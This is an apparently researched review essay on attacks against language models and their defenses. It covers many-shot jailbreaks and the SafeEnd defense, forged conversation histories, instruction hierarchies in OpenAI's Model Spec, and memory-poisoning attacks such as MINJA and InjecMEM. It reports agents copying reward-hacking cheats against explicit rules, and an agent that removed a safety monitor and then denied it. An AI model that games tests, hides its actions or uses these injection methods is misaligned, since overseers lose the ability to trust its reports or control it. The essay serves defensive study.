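Chen and colleagues developed SafeEnd from a theory of why many-shot attacks work. They first measured a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, at the last token of each prompt in a set of ordinary harmful and harmless requests. The two directions in which these activations varied most roughly separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones. The researchers then tracked how the activations for a single harmful request shifted along these directions as they placed more invented dialogues before it.

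After one dialogue, the request was still among the harmful ones. It moved steadily toward the harmless ones after two, four and eight dialogues, and was fully among them after 16. This happened in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The dialogues seem to gradually stop the model from recognizing the request as one to refuse.

Chen and colleagues plotted the drift only for harmful dialogues, so their measurement doesn't establish that the harmful content causes it. Kim and colleagues had found that harmless dialogues could also weaken Llama's refusals, so the same plot for harmless dialogues, such as cooking tips, would have been a useful comparison.

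To explain the drift, Chen and colleagues compare the dialogues to fine-tuning. Suppose an attacker could train the model directly on N harmful questions and answers. In its simplest form, the training would change the parameters from Θ₀ to

Θ_harm = Θ₀ − α · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, the direction in which a change of parameters would make the model's error on that answer grow fastest. Subtracting it makes the harmful answer more likely, and α sets the size of the step. The theory is that putting the same N examples in the context moves the activations as if the model had taken such a step:

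shift in activations ≈ −(η/N) · J · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

J describes how the activations for the final request respond to small changes in the parameters, and η is the size of the imagined step.

Part of this rests on a theorem by Dherin and colleagues, which guarantees an equivalent correction to the weights, at least for a simplified block of a model. It does not guarantee that the correction points in the same direction as training on those harmful answers would. Chen and colleagues build that into their definition by writing the activations in context as those of a model that has taken the gradient step. They then keep only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which is accurate when the step is small, but it is not obvious that a change big enough to turn refusal into compliance is small. They present the result as a proof in the main text, but in their limitations they call it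 an approximation that leaves out some details of the architecture and of the model's safety training.

The formula doesn't readily explain why more examples make the attack stronger, though it is meant to. Real training adds up the gradients, so more examples produce a bigger change. The formula for the activations divides their sum by N, which makes it an average. If the dialogues are much alike, the average is about the same for 16 dialogues as for 256, so the attack should not get stronger unless η also grows with the number of examples. Chen and colleagues don't derive that growth.

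The effect of position is another difficulty for the simple additive theory behind SafeEnd. Chen and colleagues explain SafeEnd as adding a "safe" shift to the harmful one, and suggest that one refusal can outweigh many harmful answers because safety training has made refusal such a concentrated target. But a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a refusal at the start should work as well as one at the end. In the experiment, a refusal at the start left the attack success rate at 58.0%. This supports their design, as they say, but it counts against the theory.

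### Which question the model is answering

In chat models of this kind, each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. An example placed after the user's request therefore can't change how the model has represented the request. It can only affect what comes later, including the reply. So SafeEnd can't literally bring the representation of the harmful request back to where it was, which is how Chen and colleagues describe its effect.

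SafeEnd may work simply because the last thing the model reads before replying is a question about security checks and a refusal to answer it, rather than the attacker's request. A model that continued this pattern would probably refuse again, whatever the attacker had asked. The judge checks for harmful content, so a reply that ignored the attacker's request completely would still count as a success for the defense.

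The model kept its score in mathematics when the example was appended to harmless questions, which is evidence that it does not always respond to the example instead of the question before it. But those tests contained no attack. A better test would put a harmless question after a long series of harmful dialogues and then add the SafeEnd example. A refusal would suggest that the example decides the answer, while a normal reply would suggest that the model still judges the user's request on its merits. Reading the refusals to see which request they mention would also help. Chen and colleagues report neither check.

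Two of the attacks Chen and colleagues used, Crescendo and X-Teaming, adjust to the model's replies over several messages. SafeEnd reduced the success of both to 0.0% on all four models and both sets of requests, but neither attack was designed around SafeEnd. The SafeEnd example is fixed and published, so a determined attacker could prepare for it, which matters for how long the defense would hold up. Chen and colleagues did not test such an attacker, and they list "more adaptive adversaries" among the tasks for future work.

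### When the earlier example is real

The examples so far came from attackers or developers who wanted to influence a model. AI agents that work in teams can also be influenced by seeing each other's work, even when nobody forges anything. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was one session of a model, and most used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

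Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

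Part of the gap between 7% and 94% came from a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats. One accepted cheat raised the main model's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and that of gpt-5.6-terra, which copied least of the three, from 17% to 58%. The effect is still large, but 44% is a fairer baseline for the main model than 7%.

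Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Such examples therefore don't influence every model, although this was the only Anthropic model in the study.

These cheats were better precedents than anything in a many-shot attack. They were authentic, because an agent really had submitted the code and the check had accepted it. (Some experiments used a planted record, but its code came from a real cheater in an earlier experiment.) They were also relevant, since they solved the problem at hand. But they lacked authority, because an automatic check that accepts whatever passes the tests cannot waive a rule in the instructions. The agents still often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning as a reason to copy the cheat.

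Vaid also looked for this inside a small open model, using a probe trained to detect a statement permitting cheating. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The two uncertainty ranges overlap.

Fabricated cheats can be less persuasive than real ones. Agents copied other agents' cheats in 48 of 84 cases, but copied ones the experimenters had written in only 11 of 84. The reason is unclear, but Ye and colleagues' finding that style matters suggests that models may more easily adopt code written in their own style.

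Similar things have happened outside controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that shared a library of mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every proof its checker accepted. One agent made a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. The fraudulent proofs went into the library, where other agents found them while looking for good technique.

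Such incidents can't show how strong the influence was. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that in another case, agents probably found the message board recommending exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The examples may then have helped justify what they were doing anyway. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

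### Examples marked as bad

To test whether rejecting a cheat stops it from spreading, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Agents were much more likely to copy the cheat when it was labeled as accepted, but most agents still copied it when it was labeled as rejected. When the record included a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

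In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw the cheat with the reviewer's verdict, 34% cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That seems a bit strong for this experiment, because 34% is far below the 94% that followed acceptance, though the two figures come from different set-ups. But the 34% is still about five times the rate for agents working alone.

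Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy cheats, and the rejected cheats help to distinguish them. One is that an accepted cheat suggests cheating is permitted. The other is that any working cheat provides a method. An honest agent on one of these problems had only code that failed the test, while the record contained code that passed. Rejecting a cheat removes the suggestion of permission but still shows how the cheat works. Even showing solitary agents a cheat as anonymous code, with no verdict, raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

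This may explain why Liu and colleagues got a more reassuring result. In their experiment, labeling pieces of reckless advice as bad examples stopped them from influencing Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeating the advice would not have helped that model achieve anything, whereas the bad example showed Vaid's agents how to pass their test.

Warnings from other agents reduced cheating if they came before the cheat was accepted. When an honest teammate posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% if it had already been accepted. A second warning removed most of the remaining cheating where the record was unlabeled. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. The placement of the warning also seemed to matter. In a separate experiment with an accepted cheat, a note in the record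 above an honest agent's code had almost no effect, with 78 of 84 agents cheating, compared with 81 without it.

The influence lasted mainly while the example stayed in the context. Some agents saw an accepted cheat in their first record, then got a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. They cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the previous agent had seen the accepted cheat and 32% if the previous agent's record had been empty. Clearing the context may therefore help more than adding another verdict to it.

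A refusal of the kind Wei and colleagues used is safer to show a model than a rejected cheat, because it contains the harmful request and the correct response but not the harmful answer. A rejected cheat contains the whole forbidden solution, followed by a remark that it was wrong. A developer who wants to teach with bad examples, such as a casebook that includes refused requests, would do better to describe the violation than to reproduce a working version of it. Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test, so it is uncertain how far this applies to other work. Vaid also always left the rejected code where agents could read it, and proposes testing next whether removing it from the record would stop the spread.

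## Claims that a request was already approved

Someone who wants a model to break a rule can claim that a person in charge has already approved it, without giving examples of other people breaking the rule. The claim takes one sentence and may be true. Whether the model should act on it is mostly a question of authority, which OpenAI's Model Spec covers in detail.

### Who outranks whom in the Model Spec

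OpenAI's Model Spec defines five levels of authority for instructions. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules also come from OpenAI but can vary with the product or the user's age. Developer instructions come from whoever built the application, and user instructions come from the person typing. Guidelines are defaults that even a hint can override, so a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing. Quoted passages, tool outputs and the assistant's own messages have no authority. The model can use them as information, but should ignore any instructions in them unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

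Root and system had equal authority until September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Root now ranks higher, so even a real approval has no effect if the approver lacked the authority to give it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" in which the model should ignore all safety policies, and the user then makes a prohibited request. The model should refuse regardless of who sent the system message, because no system message can lift a root rule.

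Three provisions of the October 2025 version, introduced earlier, apply to forged approvals. Developers may write assistant messages, but assistant and tool messages carry no authority, and lower-level content should not change how the model interprets higher-level principles. OpenAI applies the last provision to moral and logical arguments as well as commands, so a customer who uses an earlier reply to argue that the refund limit doesn't really mean $100 should not persuade the model.

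OpenAI clarified an exception to the rule for tools in October 2025: models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. A model therefore still has to use judgment when it reads a claimed approval in a tool's output.

All three provisions appear to have survived the revision of October 29, 2026. The chain of command is now part of a larger section on faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, compares the August and October versions. It lists the same five levels and mentions no change to any of the three provisions. Mowshowitz adds that the Model Spec is still the only source of root-level instructions. Both accounts are selective, so OpenAI may have changed some wording that neither mentions.

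Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance, in a subsection called "consider context carefully," on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model should remember preferences and corrections so that users don't have to repeat them, but should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. It should also make no unsupported statements about what the system has saved, deleted or forgotten. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants the model's assumptions to be visible and easy to change.

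In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Either placing the order without comment or flatly refusing would be a violation. The model should ask whether she is making a deliberate exception or would rather wait a little. Her earlier request was authentic and relevant, and she had full authority to make it, but it doesn't determine what the model should do now, because she can change her mind.

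An invented history can affect even a model that follows these rules perfectly. In the 2025 version, contextual cues and user history are enough to override a guideline, so a fake conversation full of swearing could lead the model to swear. This hardly matters if the user invented the conversation, since she could have lifted the guideline just by asking. It matters more if somebody else planted it, for example in the records some assistants keep between sessions.

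### Four people or systems who might have said yes

So far the shop has been its own developer. Suppose instead that it rents its assistant from a software company. The software company is then the developer, and the shop is the operator, the business that runs the assistant for its customers. The customer who wants $180 can now claim that the developer, the operator, another AI agent or the assistant itself approved the request.

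If a customer writes that the software company approved her refund, the model can look for a developer message confirming this. Developers have their own channel, so a permission that appears only in the customer's message is suspect, though the company may have changed its policy that morning without updating its instructions. The surrounding software can check the current settings and who last changed them. Even a genuine approval from the developer covers only what the developer controls, so it can raise the refund limit but can't lift a system or root rule.

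An approval from the operator is harder to rank, because OpenAI's ranking has no separate level for operators. The shop's wishes reach the model in a developer message if the software company passes them on, and otherwise as ordinary text. A manager who types in the customer chat that the refund is fine therefore has only a customer's authority, even if the claim is true. The model can check whether its instructions mention exceptions by managers. The shop's software can check more, including which employee has logged in, how much that employee may approve and whether anyone has approved a refund for this order. These checks may show that the manager did say yes but can only approve refunds of up to $150, or was talking about a different order.

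Suppose the shop uses one AI agent for complaints and another for payments, and the complaints agent passes on a note that a manager has approved a $180 refund. The payments agent can't tell from the note alone whether the manager approved the refund, promised to think about it or never heard of it, but it can ask to see the original approval. The note can be false even if no one lied, since an agent that summarizes a long conversation might turn "I'll look into it" into "approved". If each agent in a chain passes on such a message correctly 95% of the time, only about 77% of messages are still correct after five handovers. Agents can also give false accounts of their own actions. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

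OpenAI requires an agent to work within an agreed scope, including which subgoals it may pursue and how much money it may spend. Only the original user or developer can approve a change to that scope. If the agent delegates to another agent, the second must work under the same scope, so the complaints agent can't give the payments agent a permission it doesn't have itself. Mowshowitz notes that in the 2026 version, OpenAI added that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The software can help by passing along a reference to the manager's original decision instead of an agent's paraphrase of it.

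The customer may also claim that the model itself agreed earlier. If this supposedly happened in another conversation, the model has no record to check. If the agreement appears earlier in the same chat, labeled as an assistant message, the model can read it but can't be sure it wrote it, because models notice only some inserted messages. The server can compare the message with a log of the model's output.

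Even if the log confirms the agreement, it doesn't bind the assistant under OpenAI's rules. This makes sense, because otherwise the assistant's mistakes would become the shop's policy, and a customer who tried 20 phrasings would need only one to work. The rule can be hard on an honest customer, who may have bought a replacement because the assistant promised her $180 on Monday. She has a fair complaint against the shop, and someone there can decide to honor the promise. The assistant can truthfully report what it said on Monday without treating it as permission.

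### Forged conversation history

Models don't reliably follow such rules. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, tested forged agreements placed in the conversation history. Many AI services are stateless, meaning the server does not keep the conversation. The client, the program on the user's side, sends the whole history with every new message, so anyone who controls the client can rewrite it. The forged history made it look as if the model had already offered the prohibited help and the user only had to accept. One invented exchange was enough, whereas a many-shot attack may need hundreds.

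The Microsoft researchers tried the attack on 18 models with 11 sensitive tasks. They made five attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt worked. The attack succeeded on all 11 tasks against the two Llama 3.1 models and on six against OpenAI's o1. Only the two Llama 2 models resisted every attempt.

Counting the best of five attempts can inflate a success rate, although most of the successful attacks worked on the first try. Russinovich and Salem also give no results for the same requests without the forged history, which is a bigger weakness. Some models might have written one of the requested items, a profane rant about inflation, without it. They are much less likely to have complied with the tasks involving poisons and explosives. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures describe how things stood in early 2025.

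### Training models to rank their sources

A developer can train a model to give priority to higher-ranking messages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the intended behavior mathematically. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies. Then go through the system, developer, user and tool messages in that order, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that would satisfy the instructions from source i:

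Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

In the shop, the developer limits refunds to $100. A customer's demand for $180 conflicts with this limit, so the model ignores the demand. If she asks only for an answer in Spanish, the model follows her request because it is compatible with the limit.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on conflicts of this kind. Another model, acting as the attacker, wrote low-ranking messages, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them to make them harder to resist. Short programs graded the replies, which limited the training to simple tasks such as keeping a PIN secret.

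Across 16 tests, the trained model followed the higher-ranking instructions 94.1% of the time on average, up from 84.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model also did better against an attack it had not been trained on, in which a fake system message delegates authority to the attacker. This attack closely resembles a false approval. However, the model's score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

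A model can also be too suspicious. Guo and colleagues included tasks in which the higher-ranking message does permit the request, for instance by stating that a password is not confidential. The original model handled only 79% of these correctly. The trained model handled all of them correctly, but it had practiced on similar tasks. On a comparable test from outside the training data, the score went from 91% to 90%. In ordinary use, a measure of how much users liked the model's style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

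The ranking in this paper leaves out assistant messages, so the results don't show how well the trained model would resist a forged reply attributed to it. OpenAI has also measured its models' overall compliance with the Model Spec. Later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s and have improved at respecting the chain of command.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change how a model weighs its sources without retraining it. The method edits the intermediate results that the model stores for each part of the prompt, strengthening parts from higher-ranking sources and weakening lower-ranking parts that conflict with them. In controlled tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it raised compliance with the higher-ranking instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%.

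All of this depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) examines the software that assigns them. A model trained to trust system messages will also trust a forged approval if the software wrongly puts it in one, and more effective training can make that error more damaging.

Ranking instructions by authority also can't establish whether a claim is true. Suppose the developer's instruction is to refund no more than $100 unless a manager has approved a larger amount. A customer's claim that a manager approved $180 doesn't conflict with that instruction, because the developer's exception applies if the claim is true. A model could respect every level of authority and still be unable to determine whether to refund the $180.

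### When an unverified claim is good enough

The assistant could refuse to act on any claim it can't verify, but it would then be of little use to honest customers. It could also weigh the possible gains against the possible losses. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, b the benefit of acting on it if it is true, and h the harm of acting on it if it is false. If refusing counts as zero, acting is worthwhile only when

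p·b > (1 − p)·h

If p = 0.9 and b = 1, the left side is 0.9. If the harm is 20, the right side is 2 and the assistant should not act, even though the claim is very probably true. If the harm is 1, the right side is 0.1 and the assistant should act. The two sides are equal when the harm is 9.

This leaves out the option of checking first. If a fully reliable check reduces the value by c, mostly through delay, then checking has an expected value of p·b − c, because the assistant acts only on true claims. With c = 0.2, checking is worth 0.7. When the harm is 20, that is better than refusing, which is worth 0, or acting without checking, which is worth −1.1. When the harm is 1, acting immediately is worth 0.8, which is better than checking.

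The rule's weak point is that p, the share of claims that are true, depends on the assistant's own policy. Suppose 100 customers a week say that a manager approved their refund, and 90 are telling the truth. With b and h both at 1, the assistant should act on all 100 claims. But once it becomes known that the claim works, another 80 customers may start making it falsely. Then 90 of 180 claims are true, p has fallen to 0.5, and acting has no expected benefit. Senders can also learn which details make a claim convincing, so the assistant can't restore the old value of p just by favoring the more convincing claims.

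In the original week, refusing everyone would have prevented ten harms of size 1 but denied 90 honest customers a benefit of the same size. Those customers would also have no way to prove their claims, since the assistant would treat all their evidence as more unverified text. For small, reversible favors, this seems a worse policy than accepting some fraud and watching whether it grows. But if each false claim did 20 units of harm, the same ten claims would do 200, which outweighs the 90 in benefits even before anyone learns to exploit a policy of accepting them.

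OpenAI takes a similar approach when the source of an instruction is unclear, advising the model to ask the user before it does anything that could cause serious harm. In one example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to the page to turn off two-factor authentication. Asking the user works here because she is honest and didn't write the page. It wouldn't help with the customer who invented her manager's approval, because she would confirm it herself, so the confirmation has to come from the manager.

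### Records that the customer cannot edit

The most direct remedy for forged history is to keep the conversation on the server. The client then sends only the newest message, and the server adds it to its own copy of the conversation. Russinovich and Salem recommend this but note that storing every user's history can be expensive. Some services already seem to work this way. The Agents API that OpenAI (2026) offers in public beta lets developers change the tools in an existing session, which suggests the company stores at least part of the session itself.

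A server-side record protects only the assistant's earlier messages. A customer can still paste an invented conversation into her own message, but it is only her claim.

Russinovich and Salem's other proposed remedy is a digital signature, a code that software computes from a text and a secret key. Any change to the text makes the signature invalid, and nobody without the key can produce a new one. The server could sign each reply and let the client store the conversation, which would avoid most of the storage on the server. Each signature should also cover the reply's place in the conversation. Otherwise someone could copy a genuine "yes" from one chat and paste it under a different question.

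Developers may have legitimate reasons to write assistant messages themselves, such as showing the model the kind of reply they want. A service that uses signatures could still accept these messages unsigned but mark them as written by the developer. Signatures offer less protection for open models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into such a model, so that it rejects any history without a valid signature. But someone who has the model could probably retrain it to skip the check.

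The same technique works for approvals. When a manager approves a refund, the shop's software could produce a signed record with the order number, the amount, the manager's name and an expiry date. A customer could not change $104 to $180 without invalidating the signature, and the software could mark each approval as used to prevent reuse. Because the record would apply to only one order, it would leave little room for doubtful comparisons with other orders. But a signature proves only that someone with the key produced the record. The software still has to check that the manager is allowed to approve that amount, and a signature offers no protection if someone steals the key or deceives the manager.

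The assistant should leave verifying the signature to the payment system, which can reject any refund above $100 that lacks a valid approval. A language model can't reliably do the calculation on a long code in its context, and a customer might persuade it that the result didn't matter. With the check in the payment system, a customer without a valid approval could talk the assistant into agreeing to $180 and still not receive the money. OpenAI proposes something similar for agents, with a structured record of each agent's scope that includes fields such as the tools it may use, its maximum cost and its latest finishing time. The platform can enforce those limits even if the model has been misled.

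If no signed approval exists, the software can request one through a separate channel. It could message the manager in the shop's internal system, using the order number and amount from the shop's records rather than from the customer. The manager's contact details also have to come from those records, because the customer could supply an accomplice's number.

Confirmations take time, and OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can teach them to approve everything automatically. A manager who receives 60 refund requests a day might do the same, and her approvals would be authentic but no longer evidence that she had considered the requests. The shop would do better to let the assistant accept small claims on trust and send the manager only those where a mistake would be expensive.

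## False records in an assistant's memory

In the examples so far, the shop's assistant kept no record of a conversation after it ended. Many assistants now have persistent memory, which stores records in one session for use in later ones. An assistant with this memory could check whether it really waived the refund limit for a stranger yesterday. But a false record in the memory can mislead it as an invented dialogue would, possibly weeks after the forger wrote it.

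### From a conversation to a record and back

In a persistent memory system, the agent writes records, and the software stores them and later retrieves those that seem relevant for the model to use as context. After each dispute, for example, the shop's assistant might record what the customer wanted, what the assistant did and how the dispute ended. When someone complains about a late parcel, the software finds the three notes that most resemble the complaint and adds them to the model's context. The model then learns from them in context, as it would from any other examples.

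Agents retrieve past tasks because a worked example often helps more than a general rule. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) tested three agents and found that when a new request closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output, which the paper calls "experience-following". One agent, which writes code to answer questions about medical records, got 17% of its tasks right with a fixed memory of 100 examples. Its accuracy rose to 39% when it also stored the tasks it completed correctly, but fell to 13% when it stored every task it completed. The drop happened without any attack, because the agent copied its own mistakes and then stored the copies.

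The search looks only for similarity, which is a rough test of relevance but not of authenticity or authority. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that the search never checks whether a record can be trusted, so a convincing forgery can rank as high as a genuine one.

The writing step can also hide where a record came from. Suppose the assistant reads a web page claiming that the shop refunds late deliveries in full, and makes a note of this. A month later, it retrieves the note along with its other notes, but not the page. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent rewrites a page in its own words, so that the note reads like its own memory. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "memory provenance laundering". Ye and colleagues found that models rely heavily on style to identify who is speaking, so the assistant may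 have particular trouble recognizing such a note as a stranger's claim.

An attacker can exploit this by inventing past successes. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) presents an attack in which ordinary-looking software documentation leads a programming agent to store records of "successful" tasks that skipped safety checks. The agent later retrieves these records for similar tasks and copies the unsafe steps. A small number of planted records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved. But the attack requires an agent that runs code it finds in documents, which a careful developer would not allow.

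### The systematic study of June 2026

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) separates three parts of the problem. A write channel is a route into memory, a vulnerability is a weakness that makes the route exploitable, and an attack class is a way of exploiting it.

They identify four channels through which an agent writes to memory. The agent may follow an instruction in a piece of text to store something, follow standing instructions to keep whatever seems useful, save a summary when a conversation gets too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The model decides what to store in every channel except the first, where the text specifies it.

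Of the nine vulnerabilities, two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or track where information came from. Two are in the prompts, and one example is a vague instruction to save anything important. The other five are in the surrounding software, which typically stores whatever record the model selects without checking it.

Two of the six attack classes are especially relevant here because they need no command. In "false precedent insertion", the attacker writes up a success that never happened, using the agent's own format of task, approach and outcome. In "policy conformant fact injection", the attacker states a falsehood that looks worth remembering, such as that network users routinely re-enter their passwords on a certain website. Only the first is strictly a fabricated precedent, because the second claims that a rule or practice exists without citing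 any decision.

Dash and colleagues tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases. Both ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. To succeed, an attack had to get its message into memory and then influence the agent's response to a related request in a new session. They report the success rate for the second step only among attacks that passed the first, so the overall success rate is the product of the two steps' rates.

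| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | Influenced a later session, if stored | Overall | HERMES: stored | Influenced a later session, if stored | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command triggered by a user's reply | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repetition before a summary | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| False fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
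| False precedent | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Planted procedure | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% | 36% |

Dash and colleagues say that attacks with a recognizable pattern did better on OpenClaw. Although false precedents got into its memory more often than explicit commands did, they rarely affected anything afterwards.

Much of the difference between the systems seems to come from their design. HERMES saves more readily and loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model searches it. HERMES therefore puts a stranger's claim in the part of the input that developers train models to give the most weight. This may help explain why its stored records had so much more influence.

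The study used only one model, so the rates could be quite different on others. For email, web browsing and Slack, the experimenters put the attack text directly into the prompt and labeled it as untrusted external data. An agent that fetched the text itself might be less careful. The study excluded memory shared between users, so its results show that a private memory can be vulnerable too.

Existing defenses against hidden commands caught only some of the attacks. The best of the four detectors, PromptArmor, flagged 68% of the attacks and 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with a recognizable pattern but only 42.5% of the others, which include false precedents and false facts. Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining detectors on memory attacks brings no meaningful improvement. This is true of PromptArmor but slightly understates the gain for another detector, PIGuard.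 Its detection of the less recognizable attacks rose from 18% to 47%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5%.

### MINJA and InjecMEM

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack carried out by an ordinary user of the agent. The attacker's questions lead the agent to write faulty reasoning into its own records. When a victim later asks something similar, the agent retrieves those records and repeats the reasoning. In one experiment, this made a medical agent look up the wrong patient.

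Across agents for medical records, shopping and general questions, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of the victims' queries then triggered the malicious reasoning. The attack requires all users to share one memory. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would need to get into the victim's account, which Dong and colleagues consider realistic.

The memories also held few genuine records. The medical agent started with four and the others with none, although harmless queries from other users arrived during the attack. Raising the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 69% to 31% on one medical database, but only from 96% to 89% on another, and the rate barely changed for the shopping agent. However, those queries did not concern the patient, drug or product the attack targeted, so the records they left competed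 little with the false ones.

More relevant records made a much bigger difference in Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues' *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026). When they started the medical agent with six genuine records, two of them about the patient under attack, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B. They used only two attack queries, against 15 in the original medical tests, and a single pair of patients, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But genuine records seem to protect an agent mainly when they are about the same matter as the false ones. If a shop had sold a product only twice, its agent would have almost no relevant records to counter a forged refund for that product.

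*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only one interaction with the assistant. The attack assumes that the attacker cannot see or edit the memory but has full access to the underlying model. She uses that access to compute a short string that pushes the model toward a chosen output, then surrounds the string with words that make the memory search retrieve it. The string works as a command rather than a precedent, and the memory is only the means of delivering it. If the attacker types the string herself, it can reach other users only through a shared memory, but a compromised tool could place it in a user's private memory.

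Tian and colleagues first filled the memory with artificial conversations on 19 subjects. On the MemoryOS system, the search retrieved the planted record 46.5% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 76.6% of those cases, or 35.6% overall. On MemGPT, the overall rate was 18.1%. The search found the record less often as queries accumulated, falling on average from 61% of first queries on the subject to 35% across the first 50. The tests used small open models, and a string computed for two model families had no effect on a third. The results are therefore weak evidence about commercial models, whose internals an attacker usually can't inspect.

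### Attempts on deployed assistants

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary companies were trying to plant records in the memory of people's AI assistants. Their websites and emails included "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links that opened the reader's assistant with a message already filled in. The message asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such messages from 31 companies, including one that sold security products. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as over 50, probably by confusing companies with messages.

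The resulting record describes a preference the user never expressed. But because she clicked the button, the instruction arrives in her message with the user label. An assistant that checks only the label would conclude that the preference is hers.

These were real attempts, but Microsoft documents no user harmed by them. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases. Its stories of a ruined business owner and a misled parent are hypothetical.

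The cases involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock that Dash and colleagues list as real-world incidents were demonstrations by security researchers. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) covers a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later.

### Separate memories

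Giving each user a separate memory stops MINJA in its ordinary form, because one customer's conversations can no longer supply examples for another's. It doesn't stop a false record that arrives through a document, an email or a prefilled link, and it fails if the attacker takes over the victim's account. It also prevents useful sharing, so an assistant that works out how to handle a damaged parcel for one customer has to work it out again for the next. The shop could keep a shared collection of cases that only its staff can add to, but somebody would have to maintain it.

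### Labels that inform and labels that bind

A provenance label records where a memory came from. The software can show this label to the model and let the model decide what to do, or it can use the label to block certain actions. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared these two approaches on six current models.

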